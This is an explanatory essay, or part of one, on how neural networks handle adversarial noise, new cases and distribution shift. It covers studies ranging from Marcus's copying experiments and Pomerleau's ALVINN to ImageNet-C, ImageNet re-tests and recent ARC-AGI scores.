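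They also considered noise that is partly random and partly chosen, where the attacker may combine only m randomly picked directions. The ratio then becomes √(d/m). With 10,000 inputs and 100 permitted directions, the attacker needs a change only ten times as long as in the worst case. A classifier that is very vulnerable to chosen noise is therefore also vulnerable to noise that is mostly random.

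Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four combinations of networks and image collections, with 1,000 images for each. The average result was within 10% of the prediction, even when the attacker could use only 1% of the dimensions. These measurements did not cover purely random noise, where m is 1 and the theorem requires a much flatter boundary. In two-dimensional slices through the input space, the boundaries were almost straight except where several classes met. This supports the assumption of flatness, but the boundaries could still bend more sharply in other directions.

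The ratio does not give absolute distances, so both kinds of noise may be harmless if the boundary is far away. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each of the eight layers of a leading image classifier could magnify a change in its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product, which is the limit for the whole network, is almost 800,000. The actual magnification may be lower, because a change that one layer magnifies strongly may not be the kind that the next layer magnifies. A small limit would have guaranteed that small changes were harmless, but this one is too large to guarantee that.

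A simple calculation also suggests that the boundary is close. If each of the 10,000 inputs has a size of 1 and the weights of 0.01 have random signs, the unit's total is a random sum, typically about 1 in size, although it could reach 100. A chosen change of about 0.01, or 1%, to each input is enough to reverse the total's sign. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for convolutional networks with random weights. With a probability of at least 95%, a single step in the right direction reverses the network's answer. For typical inputs, the ratio of the step's length to the input's length is of the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs.

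The proof requires a fixed number of layers, limits how much the layers can widen and excludes the most common type of unit, although it allows smooth versions of that unit. The larger limitation is that the theorem applies to networks with random weights, and trained networks do not have random weights. It shows that a network can be vulnerable before it has learned anything, but not how much of this vulnerability remains after training.

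### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why training produces weights that respond to such faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the patterns are useful. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to the image. A dog's ears are a robust feature. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs may be useful but not robust, because a tiny change can erase or reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor robust features over non-robust ones.

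Their main experiment used the ten classes of photographs in CIFAR-10. They altered each training image slightly so that an existing network assigned it to a different class, then labelled the image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

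Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random in that experiment, so some trace of the original visible features might have leaked through and helped a little. In another version, they gave every image of a class the same wrong label, so that all the dogs, for example, were labelled cats. Anything the new network learned from visible shapes would therefore lower its accuracy on ordinary photographs. It still classified 43.7% of them correctly, which is strong evidence that the alterations contained information about the classes.

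This account also explains why adversarial examples often fool several networks, since networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn the same faint patterns. The account is compatible with the linear explanation, because a weighted sum is well suited to collecting weak evidence from thousands of pixels. It also implies that a pattern that looks like noise to a person may be evidence for a class within the training distribution.

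Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples could also have other causes, and cited a researcher who had constructed some that did not exploit useful features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later questioned whether the faint patterns should count as useful features.

A newer explanation of adversarial examples is based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that these features interfere with each other, so an attacker can disturb one feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones. This would explain why the changes look like formless noise. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, and find that adversarial training reduces superposition.

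*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account with the one based on useful features. Adversarial training makes a network abandon features that small changes can reverse. The network then has fewer features to represent and can keep them further apart. In an artificial data set whose designers had chosen which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. The match is harder to check in real photographs because it isn't known in advance which of their features are robust.

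### The cost of robustness

If ordinary networks owe part of their accuracy to fragile patterns, making them robust should reduce it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this reduction for 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks trained to resist attack. A model's robust accuracy is the proportion of test images that it still classifies correctly after a standard set of four attacks has searched for harmful changes. The attacks may change each colour value by no more than a fixed amount, such as 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that nearly all models without special training fall below 10% on this test.

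The most robust model in each category had these results:

| Images | Largest change | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered photographs as the best ordinary model. Part of this gap comes from differences in the models' designs, so Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy was then 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include older models, and the losses have shrunk over the years. The newest models in the ranking date from 2024, so there may be better ones that it doesn't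 include.

Robust accuracy applies only to the type and size of change tested. A model that withstands changes of 8 steps may fail at 16, or after a small rotation. Measured robust accuracy can also fall if someone finds a stronger attack, whereas accuracy on a fixed set of unaltered images stays the same.

Robust training also takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated that generating the adversarial examples makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as usual. Their best CIFAR-10 model reached 74% robust accuracy after training on 300 million artificial images, compared with 50,000 in the original training set. From a series of smaller models, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off at around 90%, however large the models and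 data sets became. Approaching that level with existing methods would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

The prediction extrapolates far beyond any model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, but their small study of people gave a similar limit. They showed volunteers images that had fooled their best model and estimated that people would also score about 90% on the full test. The attack had changed the remaining 10% or so of the images so much that their original labels no longer fitted, and a network could be marked correct on them only by disagreeing with what people saw.

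## New cases: generalising by similarity and going beyond the training range

Even a clean, complete input can be difficult if it is new. Networks deal with new cases mainly through their similarity to training cases. Inputs that share many features use many of the same weights, so what a network learns about one largely carries over to the others. A digit reader recognises an unfamiliar writer's 7 because most of the dark pixels in that 7 are also dark in sevens from the training set.

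Generalising by similarity works better between training examples (interpolation) than beyond them (extrapolation). If a network has learned the prices of houses between 80 and 120 square metres, any smooth curve through those prices gives a reasonable estimate for a house of 100 square metres. But curves that match over this range can give very different estimates for a house of 1,000. The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is less clear when inputs have many features, because a new case may have a familiar value for every feature but combine them in a way that no training example did.

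### The past tense of unfamiliar verbs

*On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1985) describes a network that turns the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. It has 460 input units, 460 output units and no hidden layer. Each unit stands for a sequence of three sound features, such as a sound made at the back of the mouth, then a vowel, then one made at the front, as in "came". Verbs that sound alike therefore share many units. Rumelhart and McClelland also switched on some closely related units for each word so that learning would spread to more verbs.

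Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 others, mostly regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. (The paper's summary and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy give 460 verbs, but the paper's description of the training adds up to 420.) After the new verbs were added, the network began to favour forms such as "gived" for irregular verbs it had already learned, and later recovered. Children go through a similar phase, but the timing of the network's phase depended on the abrupt change they had made to the training data.

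The test used 86 rarer verbs that were not in the training set. The network got 92% of the output features right for the 72 regular verbs and almost 85% for the 14 irregular ones, compared with 50% by chance. To turn these features into words, Rumelhart and McClelland used a second network that gave each possible word a strength between 0 and 1. They counted every word with a strength above 0.2 as a response. The correct past tense was among the responses for 60 of the 72 regular verbs.

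*On Language and Connectionism* (Pinker and Prince, 1988) counted the same results differently. Six regular verbs, including "jump" and "soak", had no response above the threshold of 0.2, and another 18 had at least one wrong response, so Pinker and Prince put the failure rate at 24 out of 72, or 33%. They considered 20 of the failures serious, including "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured". But "mailed" was also above the threshold, and it was stronger than "membled". If only the strongest response counts, the network got 55 of the 72 verbs right, or 76%. This seems the fairest figure, since a speaker has to choose one form.

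Similarity explains both the network's successes and many of its errors. The network gave "clung" as a possible past tense of "cling", which was not in its training data, because it had learned similar verbs such as "swing". Verbs such as "sleep" and "keep" also led it to give "slept" as the past tense of "slip". Pinker and Prince objected that the network has no variable that can stand for any verb stem. A rule that adds "-ed" to a stem works whatever the stem sounds like, whereas the network has only learned responses to particular sounds. If a new verb has too few familiar sounds, or sounds that favour conflicting endings, the network may produce no clear answer.

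Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that young children in a 1958 study produced the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince replied that such tests underestimate children, and that no adult has trouble forming the past tense of "soak". The children's low score may make the network's errors acceptable in a model of early learning, but it does not show that the network had mastered the rule.

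Some of the errors may have come from this particular design rather than from the approach as a whole. MacWhinney and Leinbach (1991), in *Implementations are not conceptualizations*, answered the critics with a new network that used backpropagation, more training data and a different encoding of sounds.

### What counts as similar

Training determines which features matter, so one network can treat two inputs as similar while another treats them as different. Berkeley illustrates this with a network that has learned to recognise dogs from lists of their features. It correctly treats a three-legged dog as an animal that barks, because the dog otherwise resembles those in the training set. He then imagines that the training set had also included furniture, and the only three-legged object in it was a small stool. Having three legs would be evidence that something does not bark, and the network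 might group the dog with the stool.

The dog and its resemblance to other dogs are the same in both cases. Whether the network classifies the dog correctly depends on the proportion of dogs to furniture in the training data and on other details of the training. Berkeley adds that networks with the same design and training data can still generalise to different degrees, because they start from different random weights. A correct response to one unusual dog is therefore weak evidence that networks in general cope with unusual cases.

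### Marcus and the even numbers

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, developed the complaint about missing variables into a general argument. His target was the view that networks can explain the mind without rules that apply to variables. In outline, the argument is:

1. People can extend a universal relationship, one that holds for every member of a class, to any new member.
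2. To do the same, the networks of the time would have to generalise outside their training space.
3. These networks cannot generalise outside their training space.
4. Therefore they cannot explain this human ability.

The training space consists of all inputs in which each feature has a value it took somewhere in the training data. Suppose the training inputs are 101 and 011. The input 111 is inside the training space because each digit had that value in at least one example. The input 110 is outside it because the last digit was never 0.

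Marcus supports the first premise with examples such as forming the past tense of an invented verb, or completing "a blicket is a ..." without knowing what a blicket is. The second premise depends on how a network encodes its inputs. Many networks of the time gave each word its own unit, so every new word introduced a feature value absent from training. Marcus thinks the past-tense network probably had the same problem with strange-sounding verbs. When Sandeep Prasada and Steven Pinker tested it on invented verbs, it gave "imin" as the past tense of "smeeb".

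Marcus tested the third premise with the simplest possible rule, copying the input. His network had ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units, and each input was a ten-digit binary number. After training on all 1,024 numbers, it copied them correctly. He then trained a network only on the even numbers, which in binary always end in 0. Given a number made entirely of ones, it copied every digit except the last, which it changed to 0. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples, or the number of hidden units or layers did not help.

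The reason lies in how backpropagation changes the weights. For a weight from hidden unit a to output unit j, the change after each example is

learning rate × (target − output) × output × (1 − output) × activation of a

where the target and output are those of unit j. For the last digit, the target is always 0. If the output is 0.5, the middle three factors give −0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125. With a learning rate of 1 and a hidden activation of 0.8, the weight therefore falls by 0.1. The change is negative whatever the output is, so every example pushes the last output unit closer to 0. The network learns to write 0 there regardless of the input.

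The last input unit has a different problem, which is that its activation is always 0. Changes to its outgoing weights are proportional to that activation, so these weights keep their random starting values. The other nine output units learn to copy their digits, but the weight-update formula for the last output unit does not include their targets or weights, so nothing in training makes the network apply the same rule to all ten digits.

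The result is strong evidence about this kind of network with this encoding. Marcus acknowledged that the network's answer is consistent with all its training examples. He claimed that people would make a different inference, and for this example he relied on informal tests with adults.

### Experience, encoding and built-in assumptions

Jeff Elman, who had designed some of the networks that Marcus criticised, replied in the same year with *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He distinguished inputs with an entirely new feature from familiar inputs in a new role. He considered failure with new features unsurprising, because animals fail too. Cats that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes do not develop the neurons that respond to them. People also bring a lifetime of experience to an experiment, whereas the experiment is usually the network's only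 experience.

Marcus had tried giving a network more experience by first teaching it to copy all the numbers, odd and even, and then teaching it to reverse the digits using only even numbers. It still could not reverse odd numbers, although it had learned to copy them. People, by contrast, readily turn SOC into COS after seeing that WXH becomes HXW.

In his own experiment, Elman tested how a network handled a familiar word in a new role. He trained it to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language. In one set of 1,000 sentences, "boy" never appeared as the object of a verb. After 5,000 training trials the network still gave "boy" a low probability in that position, but after 10,000 it treated "boy" as a possible object of "talk to". By then its hidden units represented "boy" much like "girl" and other words for people, because these words occurred in similar contexts,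 and the network generalised from that similarity.

Marcus had also found limits to this kind of generalisation. After learning that John loves both Mary and Susan, a network predicted either name as the next word after "John blickets", where "blickets" was a new verb. Further training on "John blickets Susan" then made it less likely to predict "Mary". A person who heard that sentence would hardly conclude that "John blickets Mary" was ungrammatical.

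A different encoding can avoid the problem with odd numbers. Suppose a single input unit represents the whole number, and the output is the input multiplied by one weight. Training on 2, 4, 6 and 8 sets the weight to 1, and the network then copies 7 correctly. A different architecture can also avoid the problem. If a small network handles one digit at a time and uses the same weight in every position, it learns from the first nine positions how to treat the tenth. Convolutional networks reuse weights in the same way to recognise a stroke anywhere in an image.

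Marcus replied that both solutions were symbolic copying operations in another form. This matters for his argument about the mind, because his opponents wanted to do without such operations, but less for the claim that networks handle new cases well. These networks generalise correctly, but only because a designer built in the assumption that all numbers, or all positions, work the same way.

Symbolic learners also need suitable assumptions. In Marcus's example, a learner is shown that 2 gives 2, 4 gives 4, 6 gives 6 and 8 gives 8. People expect 7 to give 7, but the rule "copy even numbers and subtract 1 from odd numbers" fits the examples equally well and gives 6. Marcus's network, which was given the numbers in binary, learned this second rule. A symbolic program that selects the simpler rule does so because its programmer made copying a basic operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy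 cites a 2002 argument by Steven Phillips that classical symbolic systems are no better off than networks in this respect.

Today's language models use the same weights at every position in a text, so they can usually copy a familiar word wherever it appears, but they can still fail on a word that almost never appeared in their training data. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that versions of GPT-3 could not repeat certain strings, including a Reddit user's name. Each string had its own entry in the model's vocabulary but was probably almost absent from the training data, much like the last digit in Marcus's experiment.

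### Straight lines beyond the data

Marcus's features were either on or off. For quantities such as size or distance, a network's behaviour beyond the training range depends on the functions its units compute. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks of rectified linear units, a very common type of unit. Each unit outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Networks of these units compute functions made of straight pieces.

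Consider a network that has learned to square numbers between 0 and 3. With r(z) for the output of a unit whose total is z, it might compute

r(x) + 2r(x − 1) + 2r(x − 2)

This is exact at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and at most 0.25 too high in between. But its last bend is at 2, and from there it rises by 5 for each step of 1.

| Input | Correct square | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.5 |
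| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 10 | 100 | 44 |

A test on new numbers between 0 and 3 would give no warning of the error at 10.

The output of any network of this kind must eventually follow a straight line, because it has a limited number of bends. Xu and colleagues showed that this can happen very soon after the data ends. They proved that the output of an extremely wide network with one hidden layer approaches a straight line in every direction from the origin. In experiments with ordinary networks, straight lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the outputs beyond the training range.

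These networks can therefore extrapolate correctly if the true relationship is linear, but the training data must also cover every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when Xu and colleagues restricted some inputs to positive or negative values, or kept one input constant, as Marcus did with the last digit. Xu and colleagues also mention a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts, a gap that tests on shifted images can expose.

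A suitable design can make up for some of these limits. Networks whose units square their totals could extrapolate a quadratic function, but only if they had two layers rather than four. A more practical example is finding the shortest route through a road network, which involves repeatedly adding the length of a road to a known distance and choosing the smallest result. If the architecture chooses the smallest, the trained part only has to learn addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that neural networks with suitable designs and training data could handle larger road networks than those in training. As with the copied digits, the designer had to know something about the task in advance.

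### New combinations and longer inputs

Marcus left open how well networks generalise inside the training space, and they can also fail there. In the parity task, the answer is 1 if an input contains an odd number of ones. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so the training examples most similar to a new input all have the opposite answer. Marcus cites a network that could not learn to generalise on this task, even though both values of every digit had appeared in training.

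New combinations of familiar things are also difficult for image classifiers. A network may have been trained on images of red circles and blue squares but never a red square. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on combinations that were missing from the training data. Performance improved when the training images covered a greater variety of concepts, even if the number of images stayed the same.

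In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models and described compositional generalization as "a key open challenge". Their own design improved accuracy by 23% over the standard models. It is 16% larger than those models, whereas a design that keeps the attributes completely separate is 600% larger.

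Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni made more progress with language by changing how they trained networks. In 2018 they had taught networks to carry out commands such as "walk twice", along with the single command "jump". The networks then correctly carried out only about 1% of longer commands containing "jump". In a 2023 study, they trained a transformer on a long series of small puzzles in invented languages. The words changed meaning from one puzzle to the next, so the network had to infer the meanings from a few examples and apply them to new combinations.

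On one set of instructions for arranging coloured circles, the network got about 82% right and 25 people got about 81%. It also made almost no errors on new uses of "jump". This is good evidence that a standard network can learn to combine words systematically without built-in symbolic rules. But every puzzle it was trained on required this skill, so new combinations of words were a normal part of its training distribution. It still failed when answers had to be longer than those in training, or when sentences had new and more complex structures.

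Inputs longer than those in training are a problem for transformers in general. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study of models with 50 million to 3 billion weights. After training on 15-digit numbers, the models could not add 20-digit numbers. But a model trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit numbers, and beyond a certain point, more training data made little difference.

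Yang and colleagues asked how long the training examples must be to guarantee correct answers at every length. They assumed an ideal learner that sees every possible input up to that length and fits them all perfectly. They proved that even with such a learner, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for transformers with two or more layers, given only a limit on the size of the rule to be learned.

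The proof builds a rule that accepts some input only if a particular equation has a solution in whole numbers. If the smallest solution is very large, the rule rejects every short input, so short examples cannot distinguish it from a rule that rejects everything. No general method can determine whether such equations have solutions, so none can calculate how long the examples must be.

For transformers that store numbers with limited precision, as real computers do, a sufficient example length can be calculated, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the rule. If it doubled with each added symbol, a rule of 50 symbols could require examples about 10¹⁵ characters long. Some simple rules need only short examples, but these results rule out a general guarantee that success on short inputs will carry over to longer ones.

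### ARC-AGI and the meaning of a new puzzle

The ARC-AGI tests are designed to measure how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to another grid. François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's results that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

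A neural network can therefore infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. Pinker and Prince, and later Marcus, found this kind of ability missing in the networks of their day. How far it extends to unfamiliar kinds of puzzle depends on the training data, which OpenAI does not publish in full.

A puzzle may be absent from the training data and still resemble many puzzles in it. ARC Prize publishes practice puzzles, and developers can write programs that generate thousands more. A model trained on these might already have practised reflecting shapes, filling enclosed areas and continuing lines, and need only combine these operations in a new way. Solving such a puzzle is real generalisation, but of the kind Lake and Baroni's network achieved, because the new case lies within a training distribution that developers have greatly broadened.

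Scores from soon after a test's release better show how models handle new problems, because developers have had less chance to prepare for the test. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve all the environments and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, according to the results Mowshowitz quoted, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

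This rapid rise could come from better general reasoning, practice on similar environments, or both, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score is lower on ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-2, but this may be because the newer test is harder rather than because the model struggles with novelty. A better test would give a model two sets of puzzles that people find equally difficult, one in a familiar format and one in a format invented after the model's training ended.

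## Changed conditions: how far accuracy falls

A test score is an estimate from a sample. It is reliable for data from the source that supplied the test examples, but it can be badly wrong for data from a new country, camera or group of users.

### What a test score guarantees

If a network reads a proportion p of all the digits from some source correctly, its score on n random digits from that source will typically differ from p by about

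√(p(1 − p)/n)

Le Cun and colleagues' zip-code reader classified about 95.4% of 2,007 handwritten test digits correctly. The standard error of that score is about 0.5 percentage points, so the true accuracy is very probably within about one point of 95.4%. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that with 10,000 test examples, the 95% margin of error is at most about one point, whatever the score.

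The calculation assumes that nobody used the test examples to adjust the network, and that the digits in use come from the same source as the test digits. Suppose a network reads 98% of uncrossed sevens correctly but only 60% of crossed ones. If 5% of the sevens in the test mail have a bar across the stem, its accuracy on sevens is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%

If a post office then uses the network in a country where 70% of sevens have the bar, accuracy falls to

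0.30 × 98% + 0.70 × 60% = 71.4%

The network has not changed. If the test mail had contained no crossed sevens, the network would have scored 98% whether it could read all crossed sevens or none.

If the new source contains only familiar kinds of input in new proportions, the error rate cannot grow by a larger factor than the frequency of the kind that increased most. Crossed sevens became 14 times as common, so the error rate of 3.9% could have risen to at most 54.6%. It rose to 28.6%. This limit does not apply if the new source contains a kind of input that never occurred in the original.

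Researchers distinguish three main kinds of distribution shift:

- In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. The crossed sevens are an example, and so is a new scanner that darkens every image.
- In label shift, some classes become more or less common, but the members of each class look the same as before. Richard and Lippmann's correction for class frequencies deals with this case.
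- In concept shift, the right answer for the same input changes. Many Germans begin a 1 with a long upstroke, so an image that is almost always a 7 in American mail may be a 1 in German mail. No amount of further training on American mail would help.

A post office that moved its digit reader from Buffalo to Berlin would probably face all three.

### ALVINN, a network that learned to steer

One of the first networks to work outdoors encountered distribution shift almost immediately. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) describes a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its inputs came from a video camera and a laser range finder, and its 45 steering outputs ranged from sharp left to sharp right. Collecting enough real images seemed impractical, so Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 artificial ones with varied lighting and road positions. On new artificial images,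 it steered within two output units of the correct direction about 90% of the time.

The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods, in sunny autumn weather, at half a metre per second. A conventional vision program had driven the same course about as accurately at twice the speed, though on a faster computer. The network's advantage was that it took half an hour to train once the image generator existed, while the conventional program took many months to program and tune.

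In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reported that a network trained on artificial images of gently curving roads performed poorly at a sharp bend in a real road. He therefore switched to real images, and the network learned to copy a person's steering as they drove.

That created a new problem. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the training images never showed the view from a van that had drifted to one side. When the network later drove by itself and drifted, it could respond wrongly to this view and take the van further off course, towards even less familiar views. A network that controls something can therefore cause its own distribution shift. Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve on purpose, but the network would have learned to swerve too, and swerving in traffic would have been dangerous.

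His solution was to alter the images. For every camera image, software produced 14 more that looked as if the van were further left or right, or pointing in a slightly different direction. It also calculated how the van should steer in each case. To reach a point l metres ahead and d metres to one side, a vehicle must follow an arc of radius

r = (l² + d²)/(2d)

If the van is 1 metre off centre on a straight road and should be back in the middle 20 metres further on, the radius of its turn is about 200 metres.

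The altered images could also mislead the network. Shifting an image leaves a strip at the edge that the camera did not capture, and the first version of the software filled this strip by repeating the nearest pixels. Painted lines then ended in a smear whose length indicated the correct steering direction. The network learned to rely on the smear, which real images do not contain. Pomerleau reports in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* that a more realistic way of filling the strip reduced the average steering error on 100 real images from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

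The same work compared three training methods on 100 metres of bicycle path. A network trained only on the current camera image soon drove off the right-hand side. A network also trained on shifted images stayed on the path, but its position varied with a standard deviation of 63 cm. When training also kept a varied stock of 200 earlier images, the standard deviation fell to 15 cm. Pomerleau blamed the first network's failure on the long right turn at the end of its training, which had biased it towards turning right. The comparison therefore supports varied training data in general, but it does not isolate the effect of lacking recovery examples. In a separate test on the same path, with fewer fallen leaves, the best method had a standard deviation of 7 cm, close to a human driver's 5 cm.

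A network trained on a dirt road with a ditch on its right failed in a different way. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other, when the ditch was on its left. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that they detected the road only weakly and depended heavily on the ditch, which had been an excellent guide in the training data.

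Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. He called this more efficient than training one network for everything, so it is unclear whether a single network could have handled them all. Networks of this type eventually drove up to 22 miles without intervention and reached 55 miles per hour. They were flexible largely because about five minutes of human driving was enough to train a new one. Quick retraining is a real advantage over a hand-written program, but a network that has to be retrained for new conditions has not tolerated them.

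### Noise, blur and weather

Laboratory tests can change one condition at a time, whereas light, weather and surface change together on a real road. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed people and networks the same photographs with 12 kinds of alteration, such as noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. Each photograph belonged to one of 16 everyday categories, including dogs, trucks and clocks. People saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, then had to choose its category. The team collected 82,880 responses, though only five or six people took part in most of the experiments.

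Three leading networks, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, did about as well as people when only the colours changed. They did slightly worse than people at low contrast and much worse with noise, blur or rotation. When the noise was strong, one of them classified almost every image as a bottle.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on altered images. Each network trained on a single type of alteration was far more accurate than people on that type, but the improvement hardly transferred to other types. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to the chance level of 6% on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. The reverse was also true. Even networks trained on eight conditions at once got only 11% to 14% right on the one type of noise left out of their training, while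 a network trained on that noise got more than 70%.

A network that has learned to handle one of these types of noise may not have learned to handle the other, because the two call for different strategies even though they look similar to people. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves many pixels intact, so the best strategy is to ignore the extreme ones. Uniform noise affects every pixel and is best averaged out.

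These results are strong evidence against the idea that networks tolerate noise in general. They also suggest that engineers cannot solve the problem by listing distortions and training on each, since a later input may have a distortion that is not on the list.

A year later, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) turned such tests into a standard benchmark, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include fog, snow, motion blur and heavy file compression. Developers are supposed to train their networks without them.

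The main score divides a network's error rate on the corrupted images by that of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and multiplies by 100. A relative score does the same after subtracting each network's error rate on clean images, so it measures only the errors that corruption adds. Suppose an old network, used as the baseline, misclassifies 40% of clean images and 80% of corrupted ones, while a new network misclassifies 20% and 60%. The new network's main score is 75, better than the baseline's 100, but its relative score is 100 because corruption adds 40 percentage points to both networks' error rates.

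The real results followed this pattern up to ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015. Lower scores are better:

| Network | Error on clean images | Corruption score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50 was much more accurate than AlexNet on corrupted images, but only because it was more accurate on clean images to begin with. Later networks did lose less accuracy when images were corrupted. DenseNet-121 was less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones, so ranking the two by ordinary test scores would have put them in the wrong order for conditions such as fog.

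Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested much gentler changes with short sequences of nearly identical images. When a photograph grew or shrank slightly from one frame to the next, a smaller ResNet changed its classification 15.6% of the time.

### New photographs from the same source

Test data can shift even when researchers carefully try to keep everything the same. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for images from the same period, paid online workers to check the labels as the original team had done, and kept 10,000 photographs. Every network they tested did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

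Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three parts. Chance could explain only a point or two, given 10,000 images. Another part might come from researchers tuning their networks to the old test set over the years. The rest would come from a difference between the two sources of images.

If tuning were the main cause, the newest networks should have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of tuning. They lost the least. On ImageNet, accuracy on the new images closely followed the line

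new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A network that scored 60% on the old set would therefore score about 46% on the new one, a loss of 14 points, while a network that scored 80% would score about 69%, a loss of 11. The networks' ranking barely changed. This is good evidence that a decade of competition on one test set produced real progress, and that a slight difference between the sources caused most of the drop.

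Methods from before the deep-learning era also lost accuracy in this comparison, and the best networks lost a smaller share of theirs. An older ImageNet classifier based on hand-designed features fell from 35.1% to 24.1%. That is roughly as many points as the best network lost, but almost a third of the older classifier's correct answers. Recht and colleagues warn that their version of that classifier was weaker than the original. On CIFAR-10, the older method lost 12.5 points and the best network 2.9.

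It is less clear why the new photographs were harder. Recht and colleagues could restore the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images, those whose labels the most workers agreed with. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued that this agreement was a noisy measure. When only a few workers judge each image, some poor images get high agreement by chance, and the new set contained more of these than the matching procedure suggested. After correcting for this, they could explain all but 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop. But in the same year Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues had five trained people classify images from both sets, and the people were equally accurate on each. The new images may have been slightly less typical, but this lowered only the networks' accuracy.

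### The straight line and its exceptions

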